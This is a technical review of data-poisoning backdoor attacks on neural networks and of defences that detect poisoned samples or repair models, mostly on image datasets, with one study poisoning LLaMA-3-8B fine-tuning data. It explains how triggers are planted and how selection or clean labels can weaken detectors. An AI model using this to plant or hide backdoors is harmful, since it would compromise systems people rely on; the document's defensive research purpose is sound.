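# Backdoor Defences Against Carefully Selected Poisoned Samples

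## How backdoors enter through training data, and how attacks and defences are scored

A backdoor (or "Trojan") attack plants a hidden response in a neural network during training. The trained model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained sign recognisers that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them. Average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within three percentage points of a normal model's. They then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

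### What the attacker controls

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data (data poisoning), by editing the model's weights directly, or by changing its architecture. Data poisoning is the most common method in the attack literature, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme on backdoors.

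Papers differ in how much power they give the attacker beyond that. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer outsources all of the training to a dishonest contractor, who can change anything, including the final weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who adds a few examples to the training set but never touches the training process and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. This attacker still achieved a success rate above 90% on a face-recognition model by adding 57 poisoned photographs to a dataset of about 600,000, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger.

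Work on poisoned data now usually assumes this weaker attacker. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious data contributor who can modify some of the images and, where the attack needs it, their labels, but cannot control the victim's model or its training. Such an attacker is plausible because large datasets draw on many sources that nobody has vetted.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows almost nothing, while Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, assumed full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, on the grounds that most people use the same standard ones. This knowledge matters for sample selection, which means choosing the examples to poison by some criterion instead of at random. An attacker normally needs a model to rank candidate images by how useful they would be. An attacker who cannot see the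 victim's model has to train or borrow a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that its ranking also holds for the victim's model.

### From a clean image to a triggered one

CIFAR-10, the field's usual test bed, is a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. An attacker might choose "bird" as the target class, the label that triggered inputs should receive. To make a poisoned sample in the standard attack, as Turner and colleagues reproduce it, the attacker stamps a 3×3 black-and-white pattern into a corner of a frog photograph and changes its label from "frog" to "bird".

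Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions match the labels. Thousands of other frog pictures are still labelled "frog", so this picture's froglike features can't explain why it is labelled "bird". The corner pattern can, and it also appears on all the other poisoned images. The model therefore learns the pattern as a sign of "bird", alongside the features of real birds. It still classifies a new picture of a truck as "truck", but classifies the same picture as "bird" if the pattern is added to the corner.

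The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. At 1%, the attacker in this example has altered 500 images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most commonly tested rates.

Three triggers recur in the experiments. The BadNets trigger is a small fixed patch in one spot, like the corner pattern on the frog. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint second picture, such as Hello Kitty, over the entire image. Each pixel becomes α times the overlay plus (1 − α) times the original, and a small α makes the overlay hard to see. SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds a weak sine wave to the brightness, which leaves faint stripes across the picture.

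Dirty-label attacks change the labels of poisoned samples, for example by labelling a frog "bird". Anyone who looks at such a sample can see the mistake, and even crude checks catch some of them. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to look for odd labels in a CIFAR-10 training set that contained 100 poisoned images. About 20 of the 100 were among the roughly 300 images that fitted their labels worst.

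In a clean-label attack, such as SIG, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class (birds, here) and leaves the labels correct. A person checking the labels finds nothing wrong, but the attack is weaker. When Turner and colleagues put the ordinary patch only on correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten possible target classes. The model can already recognise a bird without the patch, so training does little to link the patch to the class. To strengthen the attack, they distorted the images slightly so that they became harder to classify and the trigger became the easier clue. Barni and colleagues instead compensated by poisoning more images. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, with "4" as the target and a faint brightness ramp as the trigger, poisoning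 20% of the fours gave 23% success and poisoning 30% gave 67%.

Those percentages are shares of the target class, which is how many clean-label papers state the poisoning rate. They look high next to dirty-label figures until they are converted to shares of the whole dataset. For example, a tenth of the bird images in CIFAR-10 is 1% of the dataset. The size of the target class also limits how high the converted rate can go. Abad and colleagues point out that in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, poisoning every image in the target class gives a rate of only 1%.

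### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene at three points. Before the real training run, the defender can search the dataset for poisoned samples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure so that the model does not learn the trigger from poisoned samples. After training, the defender can repair the model, for instance by training it a little further on trusted data or by removing suspicious neurons. The defender can also screen incoming inputs and reject those that seem to carry a trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, counts this screening as a fourth stage.

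Abad and colleagues count nearly 60% of published defences as working on the finished model and 33% as working during training, while purely pre-training methods are rare. These categories are not clear-cut. Spectral Signatures, one of the oldest detectors of poisoned samples, appears under "in-training" in their table and under "post-training" in that of Wu and colleagues, although its purpose is to clean a dataset. Such methods are hard to classify because many detectors first train a throwaway model on the suspect data and then examine how that model represents each sample. For scoring, it is more useful to group defences by what they produce, such as a list of suspect samples or a model that is supposed to be safe.

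Papers also differ in the resources they give the defender. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the defender sees all the training data and controls the training, but does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. The defender also has a small trusted set, 30 images per class by default. Many other defences also need trusted data, and a comparison that ignores this can make them look better than they are.

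### Scoring the model

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out test images that belonged to the target class to begin with, so that real birds do not count as successes. In symbols, with f for the model, T(x) for image x with the trigger added, y for its true label and t for the target class:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

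Some definitions omit the last condition, including the one in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 by correctly classifying the birds, which already belong to the target class. This makes little difference when an attack has 95% success, but it matters a good deal when a defence has reduced the figure to 12%.

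Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attackers want it to stay high to avoid suspicion, and defenders want it to stay high so that the model remains useful. A low attack success rate means little if clean accuracy is also low, because a model that labels every image "truck" would score zero on an attack whose target is "bird". In tests on CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that some defences suppressed a difficult clean-label attack only by driving clean accuracy down to single digits. Yet fewer than half of the defence papers they surveyed report clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues add a stricter measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. A repaired model that labels triggered trucks as ships instead of birds has a low attack success rate but also poor robust accuracy.

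### Scoring a detector

Two rates measure how well a defence identifies poisoned samples. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls these the elimination rate and the sacrifice rate, which describe what happens to the data when the defender deletes every flagged sample.

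Yang and colleagues report a true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2%, averaged over up to twelve attacks on each of three image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 example, with 500 poisoned images, rates of exactly 99.5% and 2% would leave two or three poisoned images in place and discard 990 clean ones. Two thirds of the discarded images would be clean, but most defenders would accept losing 990 of 49,500 clean images.

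The true positive rate alone is not enough to determine whether the backdoor survives. A detector that finds 90% of the 500 poisoned samples leaves 50 behind, and Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 in a far larger dataset. Their task and trigger were different, so the number does not transfer directly. The sure way to find out is to delete the flagged samples, retrain and measure the new model's attack success rate. When Yang and colleagues did this, the average rate fell below 1% on all three datasets.

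### Comparing attacks of different strength

Papers most prominently report the attack success rate after a defence, which depends on both how strong the attack was and how much of it got through. The surviving share measures only the second. It is the attack success rate after the defence divided by the rate without it. If a defence reduces the success rate from 80% to 20%, the surviving share is 20/80, or 0.25. A weaker attack that falls from 40% to 10% has the same surviving share, even though its final success rate is half as high.

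The surviving share is a ratio, but the defence effectiveness rate that Wu and colleagues use is based on differences, so it scores the two cases differently. It takes the drop in attack success, subtracts any drop in clean accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result. With no loss of accuracy, the fall from 80% to 20% scores 0.80 and the fall from 40% to 10% scores 0.65. The defence scores higher against the stronger attack because there was more attack success to remove.

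Anyone can calculate the surviving share from two published numbers, but it becomes erratic when the undefended attack barely works. The 10% floor also affects it wherever a paper counts images of the target class as successes.

### Random choice as the default

The attacker in the CIFAR-10 example needed to poison 500 of 50,000 images. For years, hardly anyone studied which 500 to choose. Gu and colleagues picked theirs at random, Turner and colleagues describe random selection as part of the standard attack, and Wu and colleagues still called it the "widely adopted setting" in 2024. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed to be the first method for choosing poisoned samples deliberately. Researchers developed defences around random selection. BadNets and Blended, which are still the attacks that defence papers test most often, originally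 had no rule for preferring one image over another.

The choice of which samples to poison affects how well an attack works. Wu and colleagues noticed that success varies widely when an attack is repeated with a new random selection. They compared random choice with three rules based on how confidently a clean model classifies each image. At a 10% poisoning rate, most of the strategies performed alike. At 1% their results differed, and random choice generally beat two of the three rules, so a plausible selection rule does not guarantee a stronger attack. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a language model, LLaMA-3-8B, through the data for its final round of training. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. They conclude that a defender who tests only random sets can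 badly underestimate the worst case.

All of these figures describe models without a defence. They show that selecting poisoned samples can make a backdoor stronger, which would raise attack success after a defence even if the defence removed the same proportion as before. They do not settle the disputed question of whether selected samples also evade detectors more often, or leave a backdoor that is harder to prevent or repair, so that a defence that works against randomly chosen poison fails against carefully selected samples.

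## The case that poisoned samples can be found

The case for detection is that every poisoned picture must carry the trigger, however carefully the attacker chose it, and training must teach the model to respond to that trigger. If the backdoor works, the model treats the trigger as strong evidence for the target class, so its internal responses to poisoned samples should share something that its responses to clean samples of that class lack. Choosing different pictures may make this shared trace fainter but doesn't remove it. Detectors differ in where they search for the trace and in what their designers assumed in order to recognise it.

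### Two groups under one label

Most detectors work in latent space, the numerical representation that a network gives each input shortly before its final decision. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It classifies a real bird as "bird" because of its birdlike features, but it classifies a poisoned frog that way because of the trigger, while still detecting the froglike features. The two images should therefore produce different activations (the outputs of the network's neurons).

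In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender then compresses the activations to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres.

K-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poisoned. A quick check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while digit classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain the network without one of the clusters, then use the new network to classify that cluster. If it classifies most of the images as a different class from their label, such as frogs instead of birds, the cluster is probably poisoned.

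On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of samples correctly. The same clustering applied to raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, which suggests that training creates most of the trace. But in all the tests, poison made up roughly 10% to 33% of a class, and the poisoned samples were mislabelled. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues' explanation for why the method works also depends on wrong labels. They argue that the network has to tell frogs from birds anyway, so it keeps frogs mislabelled as birds separate from real birds. This explanation doesn't apply to a clean-label attack, where the poisoned samples are real birds.

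Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used a different tool on the same kind of representation. For each class, the defender computes the average representation and subtracts it from every sample's, which centres the class on zero. The defender then finds the top singular vector of the centred data, which is the direction along which the class varies most. Each sample's score is its squared projection onto that direction. With hᵢ for the representation of sample i, μ for the class average and v for the top direction:

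score of sample i = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The defender deletes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the model. They delete one and a half times the largest number of poisoned samples they think possible, so they have to guess the poisoning rate.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, each with a small coloured mark, to a class of 5,000. With 500, their method left at most seven in place. With 250, it left between none and 57. It missed 57 in the weakest attack, which had succeeded only 74% of the time, and found every poisoned sample in the attacks that had succeeded more than 97% of the time. Even with those 57 images still in the data, retraining cut attack success to 2%, against 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. These results fit the argument that poisoned samples can be found, since the most effective backdoors were also the easiest to detect.

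### When the trace is large enough to see

The top direction points towards the trigger only if the poisoned samples add more variety to the class than it already has. Birds differ in colour, pose and background, and each difference also spreads the class out in latent space.

Suppose that poisoned samples form a fraction e of a class and that their centre lies at distance d from the centre of the clean samples. The average of the whole class then sits at distance ed from the clean centre and (1 − e)d from the poisoned one. Variance is the average squared distance from the class average, so along the line joining the two groups the poison adds

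(1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = e(1 − e)d²

The same term appears in Tran and colleagues' proof. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the class's largest natural variance in any direction is 4, while each group's variance along the line joining the groups is only 0.25.

| Poisoned fraction e | Distance d | Variance added by the poison | Total along the line | Larger than 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
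| 0.05 | 10 | 4.75 | 5.00 | yes |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.24 | no |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.19 | 1.44 | no |

With 5% poison at distance 10, the data vary more along the line between the groups than along any natural direction, so that line becomes the top direction and the poisoned samples get the highest scores. In the other two cases, the top direction reflects something ordinary, such as the background, and the scores contain no information about the trigger. Detection can therefore fail abruptly even when the poisoned samples are still far from the clean ones, because the defender is measuring along the wrong line.

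Even the favourable case does not meet the condition for guaranteed separation. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates clean from poisoned samples when d² is at least 6σ²/e, where d is the distance between the two groups' means, σ² is an upper limit on the natural variance, and e is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With a variance of 4 and 5% poison, d would have to be at least about 22.

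Sample selection could help an attacker in two ways, which correspond to the two failures. If the model learns the trigger more effectively from each selected sample, the attacker needs fewer samples and e falls. If the selected samples lie closer to the clean samples of the target class, d falls. Both approaches are constrained, since the smaller set must still install the backdoor and the model must still learn to rely on the trigger from the closer samples.

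Experiments with randomly chosen samples show both weaknesses. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) varied the number of CIFAR-10 images carrying a single-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures cut attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 125, attack success rose from 63% to 83% after the defence, a surviving share of 1.33, because the defence had deleted clean images instead of poisoned ones. Spectral signatures also found none of the 62 poisoned images in any of three versions of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, even though one version had an attack success rate of 86%.

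The defence's success depends on more than the number of poisoned images. When Hayase and colleagues used 250 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, their attack still succeeded 88% of the time after the defence, whereas Tran and colleagues had neutralised an attack with the same number. The two studies used different triggers and pairs of classes.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash instead reduced the distance between the poisoned images and the target class in latent space. They told the defender which class contained the 100 poisoned images and used spectral signatures to flag 135 images in it. For most pairs of classes, the defence caught none of the 100. The researchers attribute this to the small distance.

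### Bringing out a faint trace

In the second row of the table, the added variance of 0.99 is small next to 4 but large next to 0.25, the natural variance along the same line. A defender who knew how the clean samples vary could rescale latent space so that they had a variance of 1 in every direction, which is called whitening. Dividing by 0.25 would turn the total of 1.24 into 4.96, nearly five times the variance in any clean direction. The third row would rise to 5.75, so both hidden groups would stand out.

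However, the defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so an ordinary estimate of the variation would include the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, an algorithm whose estimates stay close to the truth when someone has corrupted a small part of the data. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the clean representations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The guarantee also requires far more samples than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class, because the representations had 4,096 dimensions.

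Hayase and colleagues keep only the main directions of variation before whitening, up to about a hundred of them. They may lose the trigger's direction if they keep too few, and the estimator breaks down if they keep too many. Their program tries different numbers and picks the one that makes the suspected outliers stand out most. Its final score combines a sample's distance along the top direction with its distance in all the others, which helps when an attacker uses several triggers to spread the trace across several directions.

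SPECTRE reduced attack success to 0.4% or less in each of fifteen tests with pixel and stripe triggers, and it found all 62 poisoned images in each version of the label-consistent attack. Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues ran it on six attacks and measured how often the retrained model classified triggered images correctly. The figure would have been about 85% if the backdoor had been completely removed. SPECTRE never raised it by more than ten percentage points, and in one test raised it only from 19.9% to 20.2%. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, and it still found only 86% of those samples on average on CIFAR-10 and about 66% on two datasets with more classes.

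Whitening cannot help if the two groups have the same centre, because d is then zero. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) used Gram matrices to look for a trace that would remain even then. An image network has many channels, each responding to some visual feature, and a Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds together. Two groups can have the same average response in every channel and still differ in which channels respond together.

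Beatrix computes these pairwise values for a few trusted images of each class. It also computes versions based on higher powers of the responses, which give more weight to strong responses. It records the median and normal spread of each value. For a new image, it adds up how far the values lie outside the normal range and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold set on clean data. The method assumes that the trusted images cover the normal variety of the class and that the trigger disturbs the usual combinations of features.

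Ma and colleagues built Beatrix to detect poisoned samples whose triggers change from one input to the next. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. It worked with thirty trusted images per class, even when up to five of them were poisoned. But when Yang and colleagues used Beatrix to clean training sets, its average true positive rate was 81% on CIFAR-10 and only 37% on CIFAR-100.

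### Forcing the two groups apart

A defender can also train a model to make the difference between clean and poisoned samples larger. *ASSET*, by Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), uses a small set of trusted images, which need no labels. One training step lowers the model's loss (its error on the training objective) on the trusted images, and another raises it on the entire suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel for clean samples, because these resemble the trusted images. Poisoned samples have no counterpart in the trusted set, so only the second step affects them strongly, and they end up with a high loss.

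The cancellation fails when there are very few poisoned samples, or when the model learns them no faster than clean ones. The second step then overwhelms the first, and clean samples get a high loss too. Pan and colleagues therefore nested one such procedure inside another. The inner one picks out the samples most likely to be poisoned, and the outer one raises the loss only on those, so fewer clean samples end up with a high loss.

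The ASSET paper compares its detector with seven others over 56 attack settings. The others did poorly at very low and very high poisoning rates, such as 0.05% and 20%, and all seven failed on the strongest clean-label attack. They also did worse when a defender fine-tuned an existing model instead of training from scratch, because the poisoned samples were then less distinct in latent space. ASSET worked in every setting, but it assumes that poison makes up no more than half of the data.

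Cognitive Distillation searches each image for the smallest part that is enough to produce the same output from the model. In a clean picture of a bird, that part might include the head and a wing, while in a poisoned picture of a frog, the corner patch may be enough. An unusually small part is therefore a sign of poison. The method relies on the assumption that a trigger is a simpler cue than an object's natural features, whatever picture the trigger appears in.

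### Catching the trigger at use time

Other detectors examine the inputs sent to the finished model rather than the training data. STRIP, which Ma and colleagues describe, blends an input image with a series of randomly chosen images and records the model's predictions. A clean image of a truck should produce varied and uncertain predictions when blended with a cat, a ship or a horse, but one carrying the trigger may be classified as "bird" every time.

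STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j. If it gives each of ten classes a 10% chance, H is about 3.3 bits. If it gives "bird" 97% and divides the rest evenly, H is about 0.3 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over the blended images and flags an input when the average is unusually low.

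SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC apply a related test without blending. SCALE-UP multiplies an input's pixel values by several factors and checks how often the prediction stays the same. IBD-PSC instead enlarges some of the model's parameters and checks whether its confidence in the original prediction stays high. Ordinary predictions tend to change under these changes, while predictions based on a strongly learned trigger tend to persist.

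Sample selection has little direct influence on these tests. An attacker who poisoned only unusual birds or ambiguous frogs must still add the trigger to an arbitrary image, such as a truck, to use the backdoor. At that point, having poisoned only a few training samples no longer helps hide the attack. Selection can affect the tests only by changing what the model learns. If it makes the model respond more strongly to the trigger, the prediction should be more stable and the input easier to flag.

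The tests' weak point is the assumption that a trigger still works after blending or scaling. Ma and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for triggers made for one particular image, since blending in other images disrupts them. Use-time detection also holds up some legitimate inputs for as long as the system is in service. If the defender sets the threshold so that 95% of clean inputs pass, the system will hold up one in twenty.

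### Subtracting what clean samples can explain

SCR, Yang and colleagues' own detector, combines several of the earlier ideas. It starts with a network trained on the suspect data and 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect sample labelled "bird", it finds the weighted average of the trusted birds' representations closest to the sample's own, using non-negative weights that add up to one. The representation of a small brown bird on a branch might be mostly a mixture of those of two similar trusted birds.

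SCR then subtracts this reconstruction from the sample's representation. The residual is the part that could not be reconstructed from the clean birds. A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because thirty birds don't cover every kind of bird. SCR therefore checks whether many residuals in a class share a direction. It models them as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and one displaced from it, and estimates the displacement.

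SCR then compares the classes and examines one further only if its displacement is far larger than is typical of the others. Within that class, SCR scores each sample by the length of its residual along the shared direction, and it sets the threshold from the scores of the trusted images. It reconstructs each trusted image from only the other trusted images, because including the image itself would make its residual too small.

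SCR's true positive rate averaged over 99.5%, and its lowest in any single test was 98.2%, against BadNets on CIFAR-10. On every dataset, each of eight rival detectors fell below 80% against at least one attack. Their best averages were 86% on CIFAR-10, 69% on CIFAR-100 and 87% on Tiny ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes), each from a different detector. SCR removed nothing from the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

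Yang and colleagues used all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 but only nine on the other two datasets, because three clean-label attacks did not reach the study's minimum success rate of 80% there.

In a control experiment, they scored samples by the total size of the residual instead of its length along the shared direction. The average true positive rate fell from over 99% to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet, so the poisoned samples were recognisable mainly because they deviated in the same direction.

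Most of the poisoning rates in SCR's tests were 1% or 5% of the dataset, and the lowest was 0.1%. These rates understate how much poison the detector had to work with, because it examines one class at a time and all the poisoned samples share one label. On CIFAR-10, 1% means 500 poisoned images alongside about 5,000 clean ones, so e is about 9%. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 500 images, so a dirty-label attack at 1% makes about half of the target class poisoned. Even the 0.1% attack was a clean-label one that altered a tenth of its class. No test in the main comparison had e below about 9%, whereas the single-pixel and label-consistent attacks that defeated spectral signatures had e between 1% and 5%. SCR's figures are therefore good evidence that it works against many kinds of trigger, but they do not show whether it can detect an attack that needs only a handful of samples.

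SCR deletes samples only from classes it has singled out, so its false positives can be concentrated in one class. If it singles out just the target class, as it did in the example Yang and colleagues illustrate, all the mistaken deletions fall there. An average false positive rate of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 then amounts to about a fifth of the clean images in the target class, and 0.43% on CIFAR-100 to more than two fifths. Even so, the retrained model's accuracy on the target class was only two to four percentage points lower than after a perfect removal of the poison, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

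The other main burden is the trusted images. Thirty per class means 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and someone has to be sure that all of them are clean. Detection was worse with only a few per class. The defender also has to train one network on the suspect data, solve a small optimisation problem for every sample and then train again on what remains. The comparison between classes assumes that the attacker has a single target, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

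### Every detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work without an assumption of this kind. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. This meets the usual definition of a backdoor, but a model would learn the same association from an unpoisoned collection that happened to include cats in hats.

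The second example involves no tampering. With models trained on the original ImageNet, adding a small picture of a tennis ball to another image is enough to make the model classify it as "tennis ball". Adding antlers to an image similarly makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify it as "deer". An attacker could exploit either feature without changing the training data. A trigger differs from a natural feature in that someone put it there on purpose, which the data do not record.

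A detector finds backdoors that fit its assumptions, and an attacker who knows those assumptions can try to violate them. Methods that expect distinct groups in latent space are vulnerable to attacks that suppress this separation. A hat used as a trigger is too large for methods that expect a small one. Some defences assume that poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean ones, but a well-made clean-label sample may help. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a certain type of network, an attacker who controls the network itself can plant a backdoor that leaves the model statistically indistinguishable from an honest one, though this result does not directly apply to poisoned data.

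Khaddaj and colleagues do not conclude that detection is hopeless. They look for an assumption that an attacker cannot violate without weakening the attack, and propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a given feature when exactly k other training samples have it. The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the sample's label to the next best one. The strength at k is what one more sample adds:

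s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Without poisoned samples, a model should not connect the trigger with the target class, so g starts low. The attack works only if g ends high, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have as much reason to remove it.

They estimated strength by training 100,000 models for each experiment on random parts of CIFAR-10 and calculating how much every training sample affected the prediction for every other. They then searched for groups of samples that strongly supported one another and deleted the 10% of samples that appeared most often in these groups, or 20% in one test with more poison. In all eight tests, the retrained model gave triggered images their true label 83% to 85% of the time, close to its accuracy on clean images. Deleting the samples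 lowered clean accuracy by between one and four percentage points.

The assumption initially failed in one test, with 5% poison. A subset with half of the data contained so many poisoned samples that the model had already learned the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets, with 30% of the data, solved the problem. Too much poison can therefore hide a backdoor from this method, whereas spectral signatures fail when there is too little.

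This is an argument that careful selection makes poisoned samples easier to find. If an attacker chooses 50 samples that have the effect of 500, each one changes the model more, and the trigger becomes a stronger feature. But small groups of clean images can also influence a model strongly. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a single picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. A defender looking for a few very influential samples would have to distinguish the attacker's 50 from the only 50 pictures of a rare breed.

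## The case that a backdoor can be prevented or repaired without finding every sample

A defender does not need to find every poisoned sample to get a safe model. Missed samples do no harm if there are too few to teach the model the trigger, and a model that has learned the trigger may still be repairable. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested a defence called HARVEY on a CIFAR-10 training set containing 5,000 images poisoned by WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly instead of adding a pattern. HARVEY missed about 73 of the poisoned images, but the final model assigned only 1.2% of triggered images to the target class.

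### Poisoned samples are easy to learn

Most defences that act during training rely on the observation that a network learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Poisoned samples share a trigger and a label, so their adjustments to the network add up, whereas those from clean samples, such as varied pictures of birds, partly cancel out.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from 2021, turns this head start against the attacker. The defender trains on the whole dataset for about 20 epochs (passes through the data) and isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. To widen the gap between clean and poisoned samples, ABL changes the loss. With L for a sample's ordinary loss and γ for a chosen floor, the new loss is

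sign(L − γ) × L

Training lowers a sample's loss when it is above a threshold γ and raises it when it is below. This should keep the loss of clean samples near γ, while the model learns the trigger so fast that the poisoned samples still end up with the lowest loss. The defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, continues training on the other 99%, then raises the loss on the isolated samples until the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

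ABL therefore needs to isolate only a fraction of the poisoned images. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the 500 it isolates can include at most a tenth of them. Because all the poisoned images carry the same trigger, unlearning it on those 500 should stop it from working on any image.

Choosing γ is difficult because the best value differs between attacks. When Zhao and Wressnegger picked the best γ for each attack, ABL left an average attack success rate of 11%. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) fixed γ at 0.5 and reported an average of 26%, with large differences between runs of the same experiment. The two evaluations also used different attacks and poisoning rates, but fixing γ is closer to what a defender faces, since nobody can tune it against an unknown attack. Even when CIFAR-10 was not poisoned, ABL lowered accuracy from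 94.6% to 83.4%.

Decoupled training (DBD) first trains the network for 1,000 epochs to represent the images without using their labels. The network therefore has no target class to connect with the trigger, and a frog with a patch in the corner should get a representation close to those of other frogs. The defender then trains only the last layer, with labels, for ten epochs. Clean samples fit their labels quickly, but a patched frog labelled "bird" does not, so the poisoned samples now have the higher loss. In the final stage, the defender trains the network on all the images but uses labels only for the half with the lower loss.

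DBD works only if the poisoned samples have wrong labels. Zhao and Wressnegger found that poisoned images already in the target class before the attack kept a low loss, stayed in the trusted half of the data and could reintroduce the backdoor. A clean-label attack uses only such images. DBD is also slow, taking 19 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with half an hour for ordinary training.

### A model that specialises in the backdoor

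HARVEY trains a throwaway model to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible. The reasoning is that a trigger is much easier to learn than ten kinds of object, so a model that recognises poisoned data should be more reliable than one that recognises clean data.

The defender trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs and takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as the first set of suspects. The defender then trains a new model on the suspects and makes it unlearn the rest. This model learns the trigger but does poorly on everything else, so the poisoned samples are easier to distinguish and the defender can use it to choose a better set of suspects. The defender repeats this procedure for 20 rounds.

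HARVEY measures loss by reverse cross-entropy. With p for the probability that the model gives to the sample's label and C for a constant, it simplifies to

loss = C × (1 − p)

The loss always lies between 0 and C, and HARVEY sets its threshold at C/2. This is equivalent to checking whether the backdoored model gives the label a probability of more than one half. Unlike with spectral signatures, the defender does not have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

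By the last round, the model is so biased towards the target class that the suspected samples include many real bird images. HARVEY removes these from the suspected set using the model from the first round, which can still recognise birds to some extent.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, HARVEY found an average of 99.7% of the poisoned samples over six attacks. About a third of the samples it discarded were clean. The average attack success rate fell from almost 100% to 0.85%, and clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. With 20% poisoned, attack success stayed below 2% for all four attacks tested, but accuracy fell to about 90% for two of them.

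### Keeping only the informative half

Anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS), from the 2026 paper, looks only for enough clean data to train on, whereas HARVEY still tries to sort the entire dataset. A coreset is a subset that trains a model almost as well as the full dataset would. People normally use coresets to save computing time, and many selection methods favour samples the model remains uncertain about, because it can learn the most from them. The model quickly becomes certain about poisoned samples, so these methods tend to leave them out, even though they weren't designed for security.

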